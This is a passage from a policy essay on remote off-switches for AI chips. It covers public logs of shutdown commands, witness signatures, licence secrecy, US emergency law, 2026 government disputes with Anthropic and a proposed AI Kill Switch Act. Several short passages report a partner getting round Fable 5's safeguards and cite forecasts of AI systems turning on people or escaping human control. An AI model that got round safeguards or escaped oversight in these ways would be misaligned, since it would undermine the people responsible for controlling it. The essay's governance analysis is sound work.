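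Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. After further failures, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether in 2018. The logs supplied the evidence, but Google could punish Symantec only because it controlled a browser that Symantec's customers needed.

### Witnesses

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log and show a chip the one that contains a shutdown command, while showing journalists the one that does not. Each version would have a valid root and proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users must therefore trust each log, although mechanisms to remove that need are in development.

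One remedy is to have independent witnesses sign the roots. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof between the two, so an honest witness will never sign both versions. Chips and journalists would accept a root only if enough witnesses had signed it.

Suppose there are seven witnesses and a root needs five signatures. Two conflicting roots would need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If a root needed only three signatures, the operator could show one version of the log to three honest witnesses and the other to three more, and none of them would notice.

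Witnesses check only that the log has grown properly. They don't decide whether a shutdown is justified, so universities, newspapers and foreign research institutes could all do the job. But under the five-signature rule, any three witnesses could stop the log from growing by refusing to sign or by being offline at the same time.

### What a log of chip commands would contain

The midnight order to stop 20,000 chips might produce an entry like this.

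| Field | Entry | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Stop all work from midnight until further notice | Whether the authority could have chosen something milder |
| Chips affected | 20,000, all operated by one company | Whether the company's competitors received similar orders |
| Legal basis | A named law, and a court order if there is one | Whether the law allows the shutdown |
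| Signers | Three of the five key holders, by name | Who is responsible |
| Time | Signed at 21:00 | Whether the court approved before or after the holders signed |

The log would need each holder's separate signature to name the signers. The list of chips could have its own small Merkle tree. Each chip could then check at most 15 hashes to confirm that the order covered it, without receiving the other 19,999 identity numbers.

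A chip could refuse any command that arrived without proof of logging. This would take four steps.

1. The key holders sign the command and submit it to the log.
2. The log adds the command, and the witnesses sign the new root.
3. The authority sends the chip the command, its inclusion proof and the signed root.
4. The chip checks the signatures and recalculates the root. If anything fails to match, it ignores the command.

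Browsers usually accept a log's promise to publish a certificate without waiting for an inclusion proof. A chip that accepted the same kind of promise could obey a shutdown command sooner, but a dishonest log might never publish the command. Waiting for the proof and the witnesses' signatures might take only seconds if the witnesses' computers signed automatically.

The chip would have to refuse unlogged firmware updates too, since an update could otherwise remove the check. Logging updates would also let customers see whether the chipmaker had prepared a special version for one of them.

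If the log failed, chips that obeyed only logged stop commands would keep running, so an owner trying to avoid a shutdown would have a reason to attack the log. Chips that accepted only logged licences would eventually stop, so an attacker seeking a mass shutdown would also have a reason to attack the log. Both attacks would be harder if chips could accept proofs from any of several logs.

### What chip designers have proposed

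No chip proposal described so far specifies a public log of the authority's commands, so this design extends an idea from web software. The logs that some proposals do include mostly record what users do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests, as future work, an audit log in which the security blocks attest to the computations they have allowed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* would have chips produce a signed record of every training run above a certain size.

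*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes sample code that counts valid signatures to check that enough key holders have signed an update. The code does not require proof that the update was logged. The report says it may be useful to show which updates each party has signed. But according to the report, proving that nobody signed an update would probably require inspectors to get evidence from every device that holds a copy of the key.

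Petrie and colleagues point out that if one state could prove to another that it had issued no licence for a particular chip, the other would know that the chip was not running, even if it could not inspect it. A public log could provide this proof more simply. If a chip accepts only logged licences and the log contains no current licence for it, the chip should be idle. Inspectors would have to search the whole log, because an ordinary Merkle tree gives short proofs that an entry is present but not that one is absent. They would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chip.

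### Recording requests and refusals

An authority could shut down all of a company's chips by letting their licences lapse. This requires no command, so a log that contained only commands might be empty.

The log would reveal this only if it included licence requests as well as the replies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which the authority would approve or deny each request according to current risks, the user's legal status and compliance with safety rules. The log could record which of these grounds applied to each refusal, along with the evidence or where a court could find it.

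Owners would need to submit requests to the log themselves, because an authority that wanted to ignore a request could otherwise leave it out. Certificate Transparency already lets anyone submit a certificate, but to keep out junk, its logs accept only certificates that trace back to a recognised authority. A chip log could similarly accept only requests signed by a genuine chip.

Suppose licences last seven days, owners must request renewal three days before expiry, and the authority must reply within one day. If it does not reply, everyone can see the missed deadline two days before the chips stop, and the owner can take the evidence to court. If licences lasted only a few hours, a judge would probably not see the evidence until after the shutdown.

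The log would also show discrimination through delays. If one company's renewals usually took an hour and its competitor's took 20 hours, the authority would have to explain the difference, even if it had never refused anyone. Without a public record, each company would know only its own waiting times.

With embedded off-switches, recording each of two billion licences a day would be wasteful. The authority could instead make one daily entry per company, containing the root of a smaller tree of that company's licences.

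A bolder rule would have chips renew their own licences if a logged request went unanswered for two days. To stop a chip, the authority would have to publish a refusal. But the owner controls what reaches the chip and could hide the refusal from it. To prevent this, the chip would need a fresh statement from the log that no refusal existed, and the log's operator could then stop the chip by withholding that statement.

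### Secrecy

Governments already give telephone and internet companies secret orders, and may want to do the same with chips. The case for secrecy is stronger before a shutdown than after it, because an owner who saw a stop command in the log before it reached the chips could disconnect them. Unlike a wiretap, which works only while its target is unaware of it, a shutdown is obvious to the owner once the chips stop. Continued secrecy would mainly keep the reasons from the owner, or keep the whole matter from the public.

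A log could also expose sensitive sites. If it named military chips, a foreign intelligence service could learn how many there were and when they were running. Routine renewals might show competitors that a company was expanding. Certificate Transparency has a similar drawback, because the names in certificates have sometimes revealed internal systems or unannounced products. Leaving out addresses and owners' names would help, but the number of chips and the timing of log entries could still identify a company.

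Delayed publication is one compromise. *Technical Options* suggests giving regulators access to developers' workload logs after a set delay, so that developers worry less about their latest secrets leaking. A delay could protect officials too. The log would show a command's hash immediately and its full text after, say, 90 days. The owner could challenge the shutdown in the meantime, but would not know whether competitors had received the same order. Journalists and legislators might learn of an abuse only after the company had lost its customers.

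A sealed entry could stay secret for longer. The log would contain only a code made from the command and a random number, like the sealed registry records described earlier, and a judge would keep both. The chip could still check that the entry was in the log, and the authority could not later change the date or the reasons. But the public could not tell an order against a smuggler from one against an opposition newspaper, so the protection would depend on the judge.

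The number of sealed entries would still be visible. Most legislatures would ask questions about a rise from three a month to 400. An authority could hide such a rise by adding dummy entries every month, but the judge could prevent this by publishing a count of the real ones.

The affected company should probably receive its own sealed log entry as soon as its chips stop, so that its lawyers have a specific command to challenge. This would make a leak more likely, but the company would already know the most important fact, that its chips had been shut down.

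### Exposure without prevention

Laurie and colleagues write that logs do not themselves prevent false certificates, and a log of shutdown commands would not prevent a wrongful shutdown either. It might deter key holders who expected to answer to a court or an electorate, but a president who had stopped obeying the courts might not care. Google could make Chrome stop trusting Symantec's certificates, but no browser maker has similar power over a government.

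A waiting period would give others time to respond to a logged command. Chips could be designed to shut down only after a stop command had been public for 24 hours, so their owner could ask a judge to block it. But an official who wanted to stop 20,000 chips by midnight could not use such a system, and an abuser would invoke any exception made for emergencies.

The chips could instead shut down immediately on an emergency command but restart after three days unless the log contained a second, court-approved order. A false emergency would stop the company's work for three days instead of six months. The key holders could declare a new emergency every three days, but each declaration would need their signatures and a stated reason, and anyone could read it.

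## Whether chip controls raise or lower the danger on balance

A US president who wanted to shut down an AI company's compute tomorrow would have no off-switch, but could try several existing laws. Whether chip controls raise or lower the danger depends on how much they would add to those laws, both in preventing a dangerous concentration of power and in making one possible.

### What the law already allows

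The Defense Production Act of 1950, the legal basis for the revoked reporting order, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An official might use it to make a cloud provider run the Pentagon's AI jobs before anyone else's. The government would have to pay, but it could use the machines without sending anyone to the data center. The Act does not clearly let the government order a company to leave machines idle. The president must also find that a product is scarce and essential to defence before using the Act to control its general distribution to civilians, though that would not be hard to argue about AI chips. The original Act allowed the president to requisition equipment outright, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

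The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is better suited to denying AI capability. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat largely from abroad, officials can block dealings in property that a foreigner has an interest in. They could freeze a Chinese company's cluster in Virginia, or stop American cloud providers from serving a named foreign customer. They mostly cannot use the law against an American company's own machines. The law also forbids controls on "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that an AI model and its answers arguably fall under that exception.

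Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to allowing seizure. During a war or a threat of war, the president may close facilities for wire communication or have a government department take them over, with fair payment to the owners. Congress wrote this with telephone and telegraph lines in mind, and whether it covers data centres is untested. Cutting a data centre's cables would probably be easier to defend in court than taking over its chips. This would cut off customers, but a training run inside the building could continue.

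In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies complied under protest and sued, and nearly eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such power. The case is reassuring because a court stopped a seizure in wartime and the president obeyed. But eight weeks could matter much more in AI than in steel. If AI systems had made research five times as fast, as in the earlier illustration, a government that controlled them for eight weeks would gain about 40 weeks of progress at today's pace.

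The European Union's main power is over AI models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, and can fine it heavily for refusing. This limits what the company may offer in Europe but does not affect its chips. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is much broader. Once the state orders a mobilisation, officials may requisition equipment and facilities from any organisation, but must return them or pay compensation afterwards.

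### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to label it a "supply chain risk", which would keep its products out of defence work. He chose the label. It is hard to see both threats as neutral judgements about security, because the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that Claude was too risky for the military to use.

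Anthropic went to court. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reported that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, but Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) described the designation as still in force in mid-June. Both reports may be right, because the Pentagon relied on two statutes and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The dispute put Anthropic's government business at risk but did not affect its compute, and the company released its most capable models in June.

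### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A second dispute over those models soon followed. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign users, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect a global kill switch.

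The department sent an "is informed" letter rather than using any of the three emergency laws. Such a letter privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters are fairly routine for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The legal basis was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere and did not explain what military use it was meant to prevent. The letter also depended on treating access to a model as an export. A user abroad who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House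 had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. A partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

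Hegseth celebrated the order, and some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for the earlier dispute. But the administration soon put pressure on one of Anthropic's competitors too. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. A personal grudge is therefore a less complete explanation for the order against Anthropic.

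The suspension ended by negotiation. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. One of Anthropic's customers had sued a week earlier, but the government withdrew the order before the suit could have much effect. In return, Anthropic pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The government thus gained influence over models Anthropic had not yet released. Whoever held an off-switch could bargain the same way, by threatening the company's training as well as its sales.

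### Proposals since July 2026

The bill that comes closest to giving officials the power to halt compute is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The company's own staff would carry out the order, so the chips would not need a built-in off switch.

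A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The Secretary would have to consult two other senior officials, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress.

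The weakest protection is the definition of an incident. Besides disasters that kill at least ten people or cost at least $100 million, it includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill doesn't define. AI systems often misread instructions, so a Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company might soon find an incident to cite. The bill may also miss some cases that worry its supporters, because it covers companies that offer their systems to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

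Another bill, the American AI Security Act of 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a shutdown would stay in place if officials were slow to act.

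On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu wants it passed before the end of the year, and from January he will be in the leadership of a Democratic House. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump promised before the midterm elections to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, but that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Neither bill would put a switch in a chip, but the licensing bill that Foster plans for 2027 would.

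### What hardware would add

Remote shutdown would save little time against a domestic company that obeys the law. Anthropic withdrew its models on the evening it received the letter, which would have met the invented official's midnight deadline. If a company refused, the government would need fines, a court order and perhaps marshals to enforce it, and a signed shutdown command could save days or weeks.

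The ability to stop chips abroad would be a much larger addition to American power. The United States can punish an American supplier and withhold new chips, but its laws cannot stop a chip that is already running in Shanghai. An operating licence could stop that chip. It could also stop chips in a friendly country without that country's consent, which worries American allies.

A remote off-switch would be more precise only in some cases. The Fable order was aimed at foreigners but cut off everyone, and an off-switch would not have prevented that, because Americans and foreigners use the same chips. It could still stop a company's training cluster while leaving the machines that serve hospitals running. A careful official would use that precision to limit the damage, but an abuser might use it to hurt one rival without provoking a public outcry.

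The law also depends on many people. Government lawyers have to approve an order, executives have to accept it, engineers have to carry it out, and police may have to enforce it. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a newspaper. With an off-switch, only the key holders have to agree. People seldom resist an order that is plainly lawful and sensible, so an off-switch makes the most difference when they would refuse. It would stop the chips whether the engineers were reckless and hiding a dangerous training run, or honest and resisting a president who wants to shut down the opposition's AI.

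Chip controls help a government less with seizing AI capability than with denying it, because a government that took over a cluster would still need people to run it. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, they kept producing because their managers and workers stayed.

### A simple test

Chip controls lower the danger if they remove more risk of concentrated power than their abuse would add. Let *B* be the chance that a small group gains unchecked control through AI if nobody builds the controls, *r* the share of that risk the controls remove, and *a* the new risk they add, in percentage points. The controls help if *B* × *r* is greater than *a*.

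Suppose that *B* is 20 per cent and the controls cut it by a quarter. They prevent 5 percentage points of risk, so the total rises only if they add more than 5. If they add 3, the total falls to 18 per cent, and if they add 8, it rises to 23 per cent.

Chip controls should be judged by what they add to existing law. If a president could already stop an AI company by letter, the hardware adds neither the danger of a president stopping an opponent's company nor the benefit of being able to stop one that is about to gain too much power.

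On Kokotajlo's forecast, AI may well automate AI research years before off-switches could be widespread. If half of the 20 per cent risk came before off-switches were widespread, the controls could reduce only the other half. They would then prevent 2.5 points of risk, so they could add only 2.5 points through abuse before they raised the danger on balance.

The risk of abuse, by contrast, lasts as long as the controls do. An annual risk of only 0.25 per cent adds up to nearly 5 per cent over 20 years, which would use up the whole original allowance. This counts against permanent controls, and especially against a halt that might have to last for decades.

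### Where the four views differ

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any of the writers. They show how the same test could lead to each view's conclusion.

| View | Control | Risk without it | Points prevented | Points added | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track chips only | Location checks | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 19.2% |
| Do not build | Off-switch | 20% | 2 | 6 | 24% |
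| Share control | Switches held by rival states | 50% | 20 | 5 | 35% |
| Depends on design | Off-switch with one key holder | 20% | 5 | 8 | 23% |
| Depends on design | Off-switch with independent key holders | 20% | 5 | 2 | 17% |

Supporters of tracking expect a modest benefit and very little abuse, since an official who locates a chip still needs some other power to stop it. Critics expect more abuse. Thedavidsj also thinks a permanent authoritarian society could be worse than having no future, so 2 points of that risk might outweigh 4 points of risk of a less terrible outcome. Those who think the answer depends on the design disagree mostly about how much a given safeguard would reduce *a*.

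Supporters of shared control start from a much higher baseline risk. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people if the race continues, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the plan would cut the risk by more than 35 percentage points. But most of that risk is of AI escaping human control, and most of the reduction would come from slower progress and published research. The off-switches would help only by making the deal harder to break. Someone who agrees with Lee that superintelligence would not make anyone nearly all-powerful would start from a very low baseline, so almost any abuse of the controls would outweigh their benefit.

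No one has measured any of these inputs, and the record of other remote controls is too patchy to estimate how often they are abused. The test still helps sort the proposals. Location checks pass if they prevent even a little concentration, provided that officials don't later add a switch. A domestic off-switch with a single key holder is the hardest to defend, because a government can already stop most law-abiding companies by other means, and the key would mainly help it against people who refused to comply. For chips abroad, the answer depends partly on who is judging. If the United States shut down China's clusters, Washington might see this as preventing concentration, while Beijing might say it had caused it.

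### The close-variant objection

A critic of Plan A doubts that its safeguards would ever be adopted. The critic argues that any plan that handles the risks of AI while spreading power has a nearly identical variant in which the people who carry it out keep the power, and that they will always have a reason to choose that variant. For instance, Plan A would stop AI companies from storing some of their customers' conversations. China and the United States could sign the same deal without that rule, and the critic sees no reason why China would insist on it. Similarly, a government could keep Plan A's ban on new open-weight models but drop the rule that companies publish their research, a risk that Astral Codex Ten acknowledges.

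Kokotajlo replies that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing control, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than one global dictator. He thinks published research would help those democracies survive. He adds that the objection also applies to rival plans, since a government could turn almost any AI policy to its own advantage.

His first reply changes how the risks add up. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a single ruler is 10 per cent without controls. Controls cut that to 4 per cent but add a 10 per cent chance that two governments dominate everyone else, so the total rises from 10 to 14 per cent. If rule by two governments is half as bad as rule by one person, the risk weighted by severity falls from 10 to 9. If it is three-quarters as bad, the weighted risk rises to 11.5. The reply therefore works only if two governments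 would restrain each other, but in one of Kokotajlo's own exercises they divided the world between them.

The critic thinks only a complete halt to advanced AI avoids the problem, but admits that some structure might prevent the people in charge from colluding. However, a halt could be abused too, if the governments enforcing it quietly exempted their own laboratories.

The objection is strongest where switching to the variant is easy. If the list of key holders is in firmware, a single signed update may be enough. If it is in the wiring, a government would have to order new chips and wait years for them to replace the old ones. A location check is even further from the variant because it can't stop a chip. Designers can't remove the temptation to switch, but they can make switching slow, expensive and visible.

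### Whether safeguards would survive a crisis

A government is most likely to want an off-switch with a single key holder when it is frightened. In the table, that version adds 8 points of risk, while one with independent key holders adds 2. If there is an even chance that a crisis would turn the independent version into the single-holder one, the switch adds an expected 5 points of risk, the same amount it prevents.

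A rule that kept a compute registry secret would be as easy to suspend as the law that kept American census answers confidential before the Second World War. Congress suspended that protection in March 1942, and the Census Bureau helped the army locate Japanese Americans, whom the government was about to remove from the West Coast. In 2007 the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported that the bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of some Japanese Americans in 1943. Confidentiality returned in 1947, too late to protect them.

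Safeguards can also weaken without a crisis. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a president's emergency by a vote of both houses. A 1983 Supreme Court decision forced Congress to change the procedure, and the president can now veto the attempt. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border but could not override his vetoes. IEEPA depends on such emergencies, so one of the main checks on it is much weaker than Congress intended.

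In the 1952 steel case, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the mills. The Court had a clear rule to apply, the owners could afford lawyers, and Truman accepted the result. A company whose chips had been shut down would need the same conditions, and would also have to stay in business until the judgment.

Safeguards built into chips are harder to suspend than a statute. If the hardware fixes who holds the keys, and a shutdown needs a signature from a judge or a foreign government, a frightened legislature cannot remove that requirement overnight. It would have to persuade the missing signer or order companies and police to shut the chips down, and people could again refuse. In a real emergency, though, the missing signature might be all that kept a dangerous system running. Legislators who expect to face that situation may prefer a switch they can control alone, and they will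 probably choose its design before they know who would hold the key in a crisis.
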